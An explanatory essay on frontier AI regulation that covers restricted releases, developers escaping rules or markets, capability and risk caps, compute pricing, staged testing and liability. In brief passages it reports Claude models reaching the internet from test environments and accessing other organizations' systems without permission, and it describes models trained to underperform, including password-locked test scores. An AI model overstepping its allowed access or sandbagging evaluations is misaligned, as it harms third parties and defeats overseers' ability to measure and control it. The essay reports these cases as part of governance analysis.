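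Anthropic has released one model with two levels of safeguards, under the names Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In the June 2026 system card for both, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but not enough to reach its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. It had released the earlier version of Mythos only to trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies, and had just added another 150 organizations (Fortune, 2026).

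A hypothetical example shows how restricting access can offset a model's greater capability. Suppose an ordinary model has a million customers, ten of whom use it for an attack, and each attack causes one unit of harm. A stronger model would make each attack ten times as harmful, but the company offers it to only 200 vetted organizations, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving an attacker access. The expected harm is then 2 units instead of 10. If the company later expands access to 1,000 organizations with the same risk, through steps that each look small, the expected harm returns to 10 and the safety gain is lost.

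Whether a developer may make this choice depends on the rule. The last three rows of the table are hypothetical rules.

| Rule | Effect on releasing a dangerous model to selected users only |
|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Permit it, and hold the developer to any restriction it has promised in its framework |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Permit it, and could require it if no other safeguard makes the risk acceptable |
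| White House Accord | Permits it |
| Capability cap below the model's level | Forbids it, however carefully the developer selects users |
| Safety floor that makes every released model refuse hacking requests | Forbids the less restricted version |
| Compute share for safety research | Permits it, but gives no credit for it |

The safety floor in the fifth row, a uniform duty to refuse hacking requests, could do harm. People who repair software need to find its weaknesses before attackers do, and the floor would deny them the model's most useful function. The capability cap has the same disadvantage, but it would also protect against dangers that remain when only trusted users have access.

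A government can also require restrictions directly. According to CSIS, a federal export control directive in June 2026 blocked people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos and Fable. Because the directive screened users by citizenship rather than trustworthiness, it would have excluded a careful foreign bank while admitting a careless American one. It may have served other aims, such as keeping a technological lead, but as a substitute safeguard it was less precise than the companies' own selection of users.

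California and New York require developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a model, but their laws leave a gap for restricted access. Giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it. This exception could cover a small group of testers, depending on what they do with the model, but probably not banks that use it to protect their own systems.

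Restricting customers' access does little to control what a model does inside the company. OpenAI's policy addresses this by requiring safeguards for critical capabilities during development, even if the company never plans to release the model, as METR notes. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Checks on customers could not have prevented those incidents, because the models were running in tests.

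## Exit from a rule's scope, a market or a country

A developer can also escape a rule entirely and regain every option the rule had removed. It can change its product or company so that the rule no longer covers it, withhold a model from a market, or move to another country. The choice determines what the developer keeps and loses.

| Form of exit | What the developer keeps | What it gives up | How a regulator can respond |
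|---|---|---|---|
| From the scope | Its customers, staff and data centres | Some freedom in how it designs, trains or labels its products | Redefine what the rule covers |
| From a market | Its model, and its customers everywhere else | Sales of that product in the market | Change the rule, or do without the product |
| From a country | Whatever it can take with it, and possibly its old customers | Local chips, staff, banks and investors | Block the move, or apply the rule to anyone who sells in the country |

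### Staying outside a rule's scope

Companies have a financial reason to look for gaps in the EU AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 percent to development costs. Openly breaking the act can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. The paper uses the term *avoision* for conduct between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. Such conduct saves the company money and complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose.

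A company might try to avoid the EU's AI Act entirely. The act covers machine-based AI systems with some autonomy, so a company could have a person sign off on every recommendation its AI makes and argue that the product isn't an AI system. People tend to rely too heavily on AI recommendations, so the sign-off might remove little of the danger. A company could also run its AI outside the EU and have staff there turn the output into decisions about people in the EU. The act covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, but the company could argue that a person made the decision.

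Other companies might claim an exemption, for instance by presenting commercial work as scientific research. The act also exempts open-source general-purpose models from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risk, so the exemption is little help to the leading developers.

Leading developers would gain more by keeping a model out of the systemic-risk category, which generally begins at $10^{25}$ FLOP of training compute. They could distil a large model into one below the threshold, or spread training over so many devices that nobody can easily measure the total compute. They could also report only the benchmarks on which a model does poorly, or train it to underperform. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models so that a password in the prompt controlled the models' scores on a test.

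Most of these strategies are predicted from what companies did in other industries. Chrysler, for example, designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under US environmental rules, which were less demanding for trucks. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act. The Act was still new and no court had interpreted it, and courts may reject some of the arguments behind these strategies.

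The further above a threshold a developer planned to train, the more it loses by staying below it. If the threshold is $10^{25}$ FLOP, a developer that planned to use $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ has to give up a sixth of its training compute, while one that planned to use $5 \times 10^{26}$ would have to give up 98 percent. The second developer can't bring its best model below the threshold just by training less, but it can still sell a distilled model.

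If a threshold leads a developer to do a smaller training run and the resulting model is less dangerous, the threshold has reduced some of the risk even though the developer has no further duties. But if distillation preserves the dangerous abilities, the developer has escaped the duties without reducing the danger. The European Commission can extend the duties to some smaller models by designating them, but it first has to find out that they are dangerous.

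Compliance costs of €400,000 would be only 0.4 percent of the cost of a €100 million model, so they alone are unlikely to make a frontier developer exit. It has more to gain from avoiding delays, disclosure or restrictions on what it can release.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that a law cover large AI developers as companies, whatever models they train. For example, it could cover any developer that spent more than \$1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms produce frontier systems.

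Their main objection to compute thresholds is that training compute has become a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding in 2024, but its training almost certainly took less than the $10^{26}$ operations at which California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied. A regulator also has to decide whether to count compute used to produce synthetic training data, compute lost in failed runs, and compute used by a model that keeps learning after release. A developer near the threshold can exploit any unclear answer.

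A threshold based on dangerous abilities would avoid these questions but create a worse incentive, because a company could stay outside the law by not looking for dangerous abilities in its models.

The table applies Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold to several ways of avoiding a law.

| What the developer does | Would the spending threshold still cover it? |
|---|---|
| Distils a model to below a compute threshold | Yes, because model size doesn't matter |
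| Spreads training over many devices | Yes, if it pays for the computing |
| Presents commercial work as research | Yes, because research spending counts |
| Reports only unimpressive test results | Yes, but it may still avoid duties that depend on test results |
| Splits itself into several companies | Only if the law adds their spending together |
| Spends just under \$1 billion | No |

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts and regulators to deal with companies that split up to escape a rule, as they already do in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. They also think such attempts would be obvious because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier. Their argument is convincing for a company like OpenAI or Google, but less so for separately owned firms that share research and computing, because a regulator would have to show that they act together.

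Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers too small for the law to cover, and they admit that they have no good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. If the cost of reaching a given capability fell threefold a year, a capability that cost a leader \$1 billion would cost a follower about \$110 million two years later. A company-based rule is therefore good at keeping today's leaders covered, but a model-based rule can reach a small company that has a dangerous model.

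Most duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test, so a company with billions in revenue can avoid them by never training a model above $10^{26}$ operations. A law that covered developers meeting either test would close that gap but would also cover more firms.

### Models that companies withheld from Europe

Companies more often hold back a product than leave a market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research centre GovAI, examines 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11 percent of these models later in the EU than in the US, or withheld them from the EU. For the UK, the figure was 7 percent. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, and nine mainly to other causes such as a shortage of computing power.

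People most often attribute late releases to the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition law for large technology platforms), the AI Act and data protection law, according to Euronews (2026). GovAI found that data protection was the main regulatory cause and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. But the act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study, before the Commission could enforce them, so the study can't show how companies will respond now.

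The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet companies held back more models from the EU. GovAI suggests this is likely because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If so, a regulator could reduce withdrawals by explaining its rule sooner, without weakening it.

The four companies also responded differently. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU, the highest share. Some delays were partial. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached web users in the EU 71 days late, when it was the highest-ranked model, but software developers there could use it from the start. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's video generator Sora was still unavailable in the EU and UK in January 2025, weeks after its launch elsewhere.

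GovAI had to infer the causes from public sources, and a company has an interest in blaming regulators for a product that isn't ready. In June 2026, Apple said it couldn't offer its redesigned assistant, Siri AI, on iPhones or iPads in the EU. It argued that the Digital Markets Act would force it to give rival assistants direct access to private data (Business Standard, *Regulators refusing to engage*). The Commission replied that Apple had simply asked for an exemption of at least 18 months, and that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" (PhoneArena, *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*). Apple launched the assistant in September, but still not on iPhones or iPads in the EU (ITPro, *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*).

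Europe accounted for nearly 27 percent of Apple's sales the year before, but Apple still sells iPhones there, so by withholding Siri AI it risks only the sales that Siri AI would have added. A company whose main product is a chatbot would lose far more by withholding it. The same rule may therefore lead a diversified company to withdraw a product and a specialised one to comply.

When a developer withdraws from a market, people there are protected from some dangers of using the product, such as leaks of their private data. They aren't protected from a cyberattack that someone in another country launches with the model, or from a model that escapes its developer's control. A national rule against catastrophic risk therefore achieves little if the developer withdraws and carries on as before elsewhere.

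These delays have become less common. GovAI found no publicly released model that the four companies delayed or withheld from the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. It also reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable and the restricted version of Mythos. According to GovAI, US security policy may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

### Whether a company can leave the country

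In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive warned that the company might leave the EU if its rules became too burdensome, according to a Reuters report cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). OpenAI is an American company, so this was a threat to leave a market rather than its home country, and GovAI's findings for 2026 suggest that it didn't follow through. No US frontier company appears to have moved abroad to escape a safety rule.

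A company can move part of its work more easily than all of it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a tax on electricity or water use could lead AI companies to move their computing abroad in search of the lowest rate. Yew and colleagues suggest that a developer might train outside the EU because it is unclear whether EU copyright law applies to training there.

Moving a whole company to another country would be much harder. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad to escape the US government's control. If it kept renting computers from American cloud companies, the government could still pressure it through them.

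The US president could block a frontier AI company's move abroad without asking Congress. Taking controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell them, so the government could forbid it under existing export rules. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would also let the president declare an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, then freeze assets and block dealings with foreign parties. The company couldn't leave secretly, because smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time and it would have to move millions.

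Leaving the chips behind would hardly be easier. Chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them not to supply replacements. The company would also lose its US investors and access to almost every major international bank. Redwood Research concludes that companies can't credibly threaten to leave to stop regulation.

The argument is strong for a sudden departure but weaker for a gradual one. Suppose a company's computing power doubles every year and it builds all its new capacity abroad. After two years, three quarters of its computing power is outside the US, even though it has moved no chips out of American data centres. Redwood Research expects a backlash against gradual moves as well, and the government could refuse to let the new chips go abroad. But the company may have an ordinary business reason for each foreign data centre, and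 the current administration has been fairly lenient about chip exports. The government has also rescinded a rule that required companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the US. The government might not recognise a departure until the company had become much less dependent on the country.

A court might also reject the idea that an American company's own plans amount to a threat from abroad. Redwood Research thinks presidents have enough latitude to treat them as one, and that the recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs doesn't change this because tariffs are taxes, not bans. Even if a court disagreed, the export controls on chips would remain.

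A government that can stop a company from leaving may still weaken a safety rule to placate the company. Redwood Research shows that the government has the power to refuse a move and gives good reasons to think it would, even if the move were to an allied country, but this doesn't show that it would keep a strict safety rule. Redwood Research also makes an exception for a company so far ahead of its rivals that it could bear to lose most of its assets, and that might be the company a regulator would most want to restrain.

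The argument also depends on American control of chips, cloud computing and finance, so it doesn't show that France or Britain could keep a local developer from leaving. And a company can move from California to Texas without exporting anything. Governments without these powers have to rely mainly on controlling access to their markets.

### Comply, evade or withdraw

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply with the rules or evade them. The regulator can then tolerate some evasion or extend its reach, for example by applying its law to foreign conduct that affects its citizens. A company that still finds the rules too costly can withdraw from the market.

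A company's choice between complying and evading can depend on whether it expects the regulator to extend its reach. In an invented example, a market is worth 100 units to a company, complying costs 10 and evading costs 2. If the company evades and the regulator then extends its reach, the company also has to comply and pay a fine of 20. The company earns 90 if it complies, 98 if it evades and the regulator does not extend its reach, and 68 if it evades and the regulator does. It does better by complying if it thinks the chance that the regulator would extend its reach is above about 27 percent.

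A smaller company might earn only 5 units in the same market. Complying costs it 10, so it never complies willingly. It evades if it thinks the regulator will do nothing, and withdraws if it expects strict enforcement. Stricter enforcement can therefore make the larger company comply and drive the smaller one out. This may be good if the smaller company is dangerous, but it also reduces competition.

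Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes when many countries regulate AI. Countries may keep their own rules and accept some evasion, agree on common rules, follow the rules of one powerful market, or diverge so far that companies need a separate product for each country. The underlying article, *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025), presents this as a trade-off between markets splitting apart and companies exploiting differences in the rules. Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to insist on their own rules in the areas they care about most, such as computing infrastructure, and to cooperate in some others.

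### Which of the three developers would leave

The three developers from the earlier example also have different incentives to leave. A capability cap of 2 does not lower A's expected utility, because A wants a capability of only 1. It lowers B's by 3.7 percent and D's by 17.6 percent.

B and D both want a capability of 3, so the cap reduces each developer's capability by one unit. But D considers life without AI worse than catastrophe, and the reduction halves the value it places on a successful outcome, from 2 to 1, while B's falls only from 4 to 3. Both developers become more likely to survive, which makes up for most of B's loss but a smaller share of D's.

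Suppose a developer loses 10 percent of its expected utility by leaving. Then only D leaves. It goes back to a capability of 3, and its chance of survival falls from 37 to 22 percent. The chance that all three developers survive is then 8.2 percent, compared with 13.5 percent if D had stayed and 6.4 percent without the cap, so about a quarter of the cap's benefit remains.

| Cost of leaving, as a share of expected utility | Who leaves | Joint survival |
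|---|---|---|
| Below 3.7% | B and D | 6.4% |
| Between 3.7% and 17.6% | D | 8.2% |
| Above 17.6% | Nobody | 13.5% |

If D leaves, most of the cap's benefit is lost, because the cap had improved D's safety more than that of the other two developers. The developer that loses most under a rule has the strongest reason to leave, and in this example that developer is D.

However, a cap that gives no credit for safeguards can drive out the developer with the best safeguards before the most reckless one. A fourth developer with A's values and four times A's safety work would prefer a capability of 7. The cap would reduce its expected utility by 30 percent, so it would leave before D. Its chance of survival would be 78 percent under the cap, higher than any of the others, but 42 percent outside it.

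A safety floor can make leaving more or less attractive, depending on whether a developer keeps the extra safety after it leaves. Suppose the regulator adds the earlier floor of 4, which doubles the safety work behind D's system. If D has the extra safety only while it stays, for instance because a national institute tests its models, it gains more from the floor than it would from leaving. All three stay, and joint survival is 22.3 percent. If the extra safety comes from published research, D can leave and still use it to build a system with a capability of 5. D would then leave even if it lost 40 percent of its expected utility by doing so, and joint survival would be 10.5 percent.

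Published research still has a large advantage, since it can make developers safer even in countries that have no rule. But if a government pays for such research and also caps capability at home, the research will probably make leaving more attractive to developers.

The calculation leaves out competition. A developer outside a common speed limit can catch up with those that obey it, which may lead the others to leave or to demand a weaker limit. One company's exit could then cause more exits than the table shows.

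### When access to a market keeps developers under a rule

A country can prevent D from leaving if exit costs more than 17.6 percent, and losing customers is one such cost. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer models in the EU (CEPS, 2026). A company that moves its headquarters from Paris to New York is therefore still subject to the act unless it also stops selling there.

Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* considers when a rule in one place changes what companies do everywhere. The place needs a large market, a capable regulator and the political will for strict standards. Companies must also be unable to avoid the rule by moving the regulated activity, and making one product for everyone must be cheaper than making separate versions.

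By these criteria, Josephson estimated an 80 percent chance that a California rule on training data would spread in this way, but only a 20 percent chance for a rule based on training compute. One main reason for the low estimate was that a developer could save a less-trained version of its model for California and keep training the version it sells elsewhere. The other was an apparent lack of public will to regulate large models. This second reason is now weaker, because the EU's act, still a proposal when Josephson was writing, has since become law, and California has passed SB 53.

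Making a second version undermines a capability cap in particular. If the cap applies only to models sold in the country, the developer can sell a weaker version there and build a stronger one for other markets. A duty on the whole company would prevent this, because the developer would have to follow the rule everywhere to sell even the weaker version in that country.

A developer that would leave one country to escape a rule may stay if several countries adopt the same rule. If leaving each of three markets would reduce D's expected utility by 7 percent, D would leave any one of them to escape a cap. If all three adopt the same cap, D would lose 21 percent by leaving them, so it stays. Lancieri and colleagues think that countries with similar interests may harmonise their rules, but consider a global agreement unlikely in the near future. They also doubt that the EU's rules will become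 the world's standard, because other governments care too much about controlling AI.

Control over market access gives a regulator little influence over a developer that can afford to keep its best model internal, because excluding a product from the market is no threat to a company that doesn't plan to sell it.

### Fear of losing companies

Governments may weaken their rules because they expect companies to leave. Lancieri and colleagues warn that companies can play countries off against each other and push regulators toward serving private interests. They argue that technology companies have already done this with Ireland's privacy regulator.

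Abiri describes how governments give up safety rules, whether or not any company moves, because they fear a rival country will otherwise win the AI race. In May 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, although the ban never became law. Its supporters warned that the US would otherwise lose to China.

Abiri replies that a lead gained through deregulation doesn't last. The performance gap between US and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. That figure may exaggerate how close the systems are, since the size of the gap depends on the measure. If capabilities do spread quickly, a country that regulates alone also gets little protection from models that companies build elsewhere. Abiri's argument therefore supports rules shared between countries more than strict national ones.

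Abiri also argues that well-designed rules don't slow innovation much, and may even help it by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research on this question concerns environmental regulation, and a review that Abiri cites found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. The argument is reasonable for testing and reporting duties, but it doesn't apply to a capability cap or a speed limit, which can work only by slowing some developers down.

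In the three-developer example, the fear of exit is partly justified. The table compares three levels of the cap when leaving costs 10 percent.

| Capability cap | Joint survival if nobody can leave | Who leaves at a cost of 10% | Joint survival after they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | B and D | 6.4% |
| 2 | 13.5% | D | 8.2% |
| 2.25 | 11.2% | Nobody | 11.2% |

The strictest cap would be best if developers had to stay, but here it achieves nothing because both developers it restrains leave. A cap of 2.25 is just loose enough to keep D and gives the best result of the three. The possibility of exit is therefore a reason to loosen the cap slightly, but not to abandon it.

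D would like the regulator to believe that it could easily leave. Suppose D says it will leave if the cap stays at 2. If D is bluffing and the regulator loosens the cap to 2.25, joint survival falls unnecessarily from 13.5 to 11.2 percent. If D would really leave and the regulator keeps the cap at 2, joint survival is 8.2 percent instead of 11.2. In this example, the regulator should loosen the cap only if it thinks there is at least a 43 percent chance that D would leave. Redwood Research's argument implies that the chance of a US frontier company moving abroad at short notice is well below that. A company's warning that it will sell a smaller model to stay below a threshold is much more credible.

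## Risk caps, prices, insurance and liability as alternatives to one fixed level

A uniform capability cap can give a careful developer more reason to leave than it gives a reckless one. A risk cap reverses this, because it lets a developer with better safeguards build a more capable system.

### A risk cap for three developers

Suppose a regulator requires each of the three developers from the earlier example to have at least a 61 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. In Trammell's formula, a developer meets this limit if its capability $C$ is no more than half its safety work $S$. A has $S = 2$ and would choose $C = 1$ anyway, so the limit does not affect it. B has $S = 4$ and must lower $C$ from 3 to 2, while D has $S = 2$ and must lower $C$ from 3 to 1. The chance that all three avoid catastrophe is then 22.3 percent, compared with 6.4 percent without a rule and 13.5 percent under the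 earlier capability cap of 2.

D accounts for the whole difference between the two caps. Under the capability cap, D may build a system as capable as B's with half the safety work.

The risk cap also changes who wants to leave. B loses 3.7 percent of its expected utility, as it did under the capability cap. A developer with four times A's safety work loses 9 percent instead of 30, because it can now raise its capability to 4. D loses all of its expected utility, because at a capability of 1 it values success no more than catastrophe. Almost nothing would deter it from leaving, and joint survival would then fall to 8.2 percent. A government that adopts a risk cap has less trouble keeping careful developers, but it must be able to stop the most reckless one from leaving.

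Developers also keep more of their incentive to do safety work under the risk cap than under the capability cap. An extra unit of $S$ raises B's utility by about 0.30 units under the risk cap, compared with 0.23 under the capability cap and 0.35 with no rule.

That incentive exists because developers can use safety gains to increase capability. If outside research raises everyone's safety work to at least 4, A and D both double their capability to 2, and joint survival stays at 22.3 percent. If safety work doubles again to 8, all three developers raise their capability to 4 and joint survival stays the same, whereas a capability cap of 2 would have raised it to 47.2 percent. To get that result with a risk cap, a regulator would have to raise each developer's required survival probability from 61 to 78 percent as safety improved.

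The main objection to a risk cap is that someone has to estimate the risk. If assessors believe D's safety work is 4 when it is 2, they will let D go up to a capability of 2. Joint survival then falls to 13.5 percent, and the risk cap is no better than the capability cap. If they overestimate everyone's safety work by the same factor, joint survival is even lower, at 10.5 percent. A company that wants to release a stronger model also has an incentive to make its safeguards look better than they are.

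### Prices for computing power

A government can influence developers by changing the price of compute, without estimating each developer's risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines when a higher price makes a race safer. In its model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Higher performance relative to rivals makes a developer more likely to win a prize, and a disaster harms everyone.

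Let $X_p$ be the compute a developer spends on performance and $X_s$ the compute it spends on safety. Its performance $p$ and safety $s$ are

$$p = bX_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = aX_s^{\alpha}p^{-\theta}.$$

Safety, $s$, is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so $s = 4$ means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how well each kind of work responds to more compute. The important exponent, $\theta$, describes how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises.

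When developers are identical, Jensen and colleagues find that raising the price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$. If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its safety odds change by a factor of $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.5, the odds fall by 16 percent if $\theta$ is 1.5 and rise by 19 percent if $\theta$ is 0.5. A higher price has the opposite effect because developers buy less compute. A compute tax therefore helps if more capable systems are much harder to make safe. Otherwise, the lost safety work matters more than the lost performance.

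So a regulator needs to know $\theta$, and nobody has measured it for frontier systems. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know far less about how safety responds to compute than about how performance does.

Charging developers different prices for compute gives a regulator more options. If one developer gets compute cheaply enough, its rivals can hardly compete, so it can win the race and still do a great deal of safety work. In the model, a large enough subsidy for that developer makes disaster as unlikely as the regulator wants.

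Smaller subsidies can make matters worse. Jensen and colleagues simulate a race in which one developer gets twice the performance from the same compute, and a subsidy halves the price for whoever receives it. If all developers can cause a disaster and $\theta$ is high, meaning safety gets much harder as performance rises, it is better to subsidize the more productive developer than the other, because a wider lead takes pressure off the leader. When $\theta$ is very high, subsidizing nobody is better still. When $\theta$ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, and helping the leader pushes the follower to cut corners.

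Whether a subsidy should go to the more cautious developer depends on how the developers' views differ. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing a developer that considers safety very hard to achieve does more good than subsidizing one that considers it trivial. This may not hold when their views are closer. If the developers differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidize the less worried one. Once ahead, the less worried developer feels less pressure to race, and its cautious rival won't cut safety much to catch up.

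These findings come from simulations over many combinations of inputs, not proofs, and the simulated developers can't enter or leave the race. The large subsidy also doesn't guarantee safety if the favoured company values capability for its own sake, because it may then spend its cheap compute on a stronger system, as Trammell's developer would.

The more practical objection is that a government that sets a separate price for each company can reward its friends. A subsidy large enough to work in this model would also almost create a monopoly. A common price avoids favouritism but can't account for differences between developers.

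### Testing in stages when developers disagree about risk

Economists often recommend a *Pigouvian tax*, which charges a company for the harm it does to others so that the company counts that harm among its own costs. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows why this can fail when a developer and a regulator disagree about the danger.

Suppose a developer would earn 60 units by releasing a model. The regulator expects the release to do 100 units of harm to other people, but the developer expects only 20. If the regulator taxes the harm that actually occurs, the developer expects to pay 20 and releases the model. If the regulator charges its own estimate of 100 units in advance, the developer holds the model back. An advance tax can therefore correct the final decision to release.

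It works less well for the decision to test. A company can learn about a model's dangers by first giving it to a limited group of users, but the test itself may harm people. Suppose a test on $n$ people produces useful information with probability $\sqrt{n/10{,}000}$, and the regulator values this information at 10,000 times the expected harm from exposing one more person. The regulator would then want 2,500 participants. A more optimistic developer, expecting good results and a profitable release, may value the information at 20,000 times that harm. It would then want 10,000 participants, four times as many.

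To correct this, the regulator would have to charge optimistic developers more, which requires knowing what each developer believes. A developer that wanted a lower tax would pretend to be pessimistic. If the regulator charges everyone the same rate, some developers will test too widely and others not widely enough.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release its model immediately or must test it, and sets the maximum size of the test. After seeing the results, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

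A maximum test size works without anyone having to reveal their beliefs, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator. They all want a test at least as large as the regulator prefers, so the same maximum brings them all to that size. A developer more pessimistic than the regulator might test on too few people, and a maximum could not make it test on more.

The advantage comes from fixing the size of the test, not from avoiding taxes. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could achieve the same result if it confiscated a developer's revenue for any departure from the approved plan.

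Regulators have used staged testing in other industries. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms try new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the approach. Regulators have also run pilot programmes for self-driving cars in restricted areas. Anthropic's gradual expansion of access to Mythos looked similar from outside, but the company itself decided how many organizations to include and when to add more.

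The proposal depends on being able to undo a release. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a withdrawn model does no further harm, which isn't true of a model whose weights people have downloaded. A test on a few thousand users also reveals little about rare catastrophes, and an extremely capable model could cause one during the test.

The model includes only one developer, which has already designed its system. The rule therefore controls how widely a developer deploys a given system but has no effect on how capable the next one will be. In a race, rivals waiting for approval might spend the time building stronger systems for internal use.

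The regulator's beliefs are also the standard for what is best for society. The regulator will approve dangerous models if it is too optimistic and withdraw useful ones if it is too pessimistic.

### When punishing every risk goes too far

A regulator who punishes every shortcut may also stop developers from taking worthwhile risks. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using a race between two developers. Unsafe work is faster in this race, but it can end in a disaster in which the developer loses everything. Fernández Domingos and Han later had people play a race much like it.

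The table gives each developer's average winnings when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. One unit is what a developer without a rival would win by working safely for the same length of time. The figures follow from the model's formulas and exclude the small earnings along the way.

| Chance of disaster from unsafe work | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
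| 10% | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.35 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

When the risk is 10 percent, both developers do better if neither takes safety precautions, because the extra speed is worth more than the occasional loss. At 60 percent, both do better if both take precautions, but each gains by being the only one to skip them. At 90 percent, neither gains by skipping them. With this difference in speed, a rule is needed only when the risk is between about 33 and 78 percent.

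Han and colleagues assume developers tend to copy whichever strategy is doing better, and that punishment slows a developer down. When punishment is effective and puts little burden on whoever imposes it, punishing all unsafe work makes the 60 percent race safer. But it also makes developers work safely in the 10 percent race, where they would have been better off taking the risk. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only in the dangerous races, but it may not know how risky a new technology is until many people are using it.

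One proposed remedy is to let developers decide whether to accept the rule. Before the race, each of two developers may commit to working safely. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. If one then breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution punishes the violator. A developer that refuses to commit may take risks without punishment.

In the 60 percent race, developers have a good reason to commit. The successful strategy is to work safely with a committed partner, punish any breach, and work unsafely against anyone who refuses. A developer that refuses ends up in an unsafe race and gets 0.30 instead of the 0.50 it could have had by committing. In the 10 percent race, refusing gives both developers 0.68, so they stay out of the agreement. Developers behave well in both races even if the regulator doesn't know which one they are in.

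However, the disaster in this model harms only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster in the 10 percent race also harmed outsiders, and at most one could happen per race, the safe race would be better for society once that harm exceeded about 2.3 times the value of the prize. Both developers would still refuse to commit. Voluntary commitments may therefore suit dangers that fall on the company itself, such as a failed product, much better than catastrophes.

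The remedy also depends on a threat to race unsafely against anyone who refuses. With two developers, the threat is useful because it rarely has to be carried out. In a larger industry, an agreement that needed everyone's consent would bind nobody if a single company like D refused. Han and colleagues leave commitments among more than two developers to future work.

When a developer loses a lot by punishing others, some developers commit to working safely and then work unsafely. The White House Accord has no legal penalty to deter signatories from breaking their commitments.

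### Liability alongside regulation

Courts can adjust to differences between companies after harm has occurred by making each company pay for the damage it did. Shavell (1983) explains in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* why it may be best to combine this liability with a uniform standard.

In Shavell's model, each party knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only how potential harm varies across parties. The best uniform standard is therefore the level of care that would suit a party whose potential harm is average. This standard makes safer parties spend too much on care and lets more dangerous ones spend too little.

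Liability makes parties that could do more harm take more care. But the incentive is too weak if they can't pay for all the harm or if victims might not sue. A party that could cause harm $h$, has assets $y$, and faces a lawsuit with probability $q$ behaves as if the harm were $q$ times the smaller of $h$ and $y$.

In Shavell's example, the possible harms are spread evenly from \$10,000 to \$100,000. By his formula, the least dangerous party should spend about \$69 on care and the most dangerous about \$92. If a uniform standard is the only rule, the best level is \$86.12. The table shows how the best standard changes when parties are also liable.

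| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Best standard alongside liability | Parties that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$80,000 | 90% | \$70 | Those that could cause less than about \$13,000 of harm |
| \$70,000 | 65% | \$76 | Those that could cause less than about \$31,000 of harm |
| \$60,000 | 50% | \$86.12 | All |

When liability works well, the regulator can set a low standard, because the more dangerous parties choose to do more than it requires. This would suit AI developers with different safeguards, since a lower standard leaves them more money for protections that the rule doesn't count. When liability is weak, as in the last row, liability adds nothing to the standard.

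Liability is likely to be weak for the largest AI disasters, and after an extinction no one would be left to sue. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company can't pay more than it has, and that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms. A victim may also be unable to prove which AI system caused the harm, or even that one was involved.

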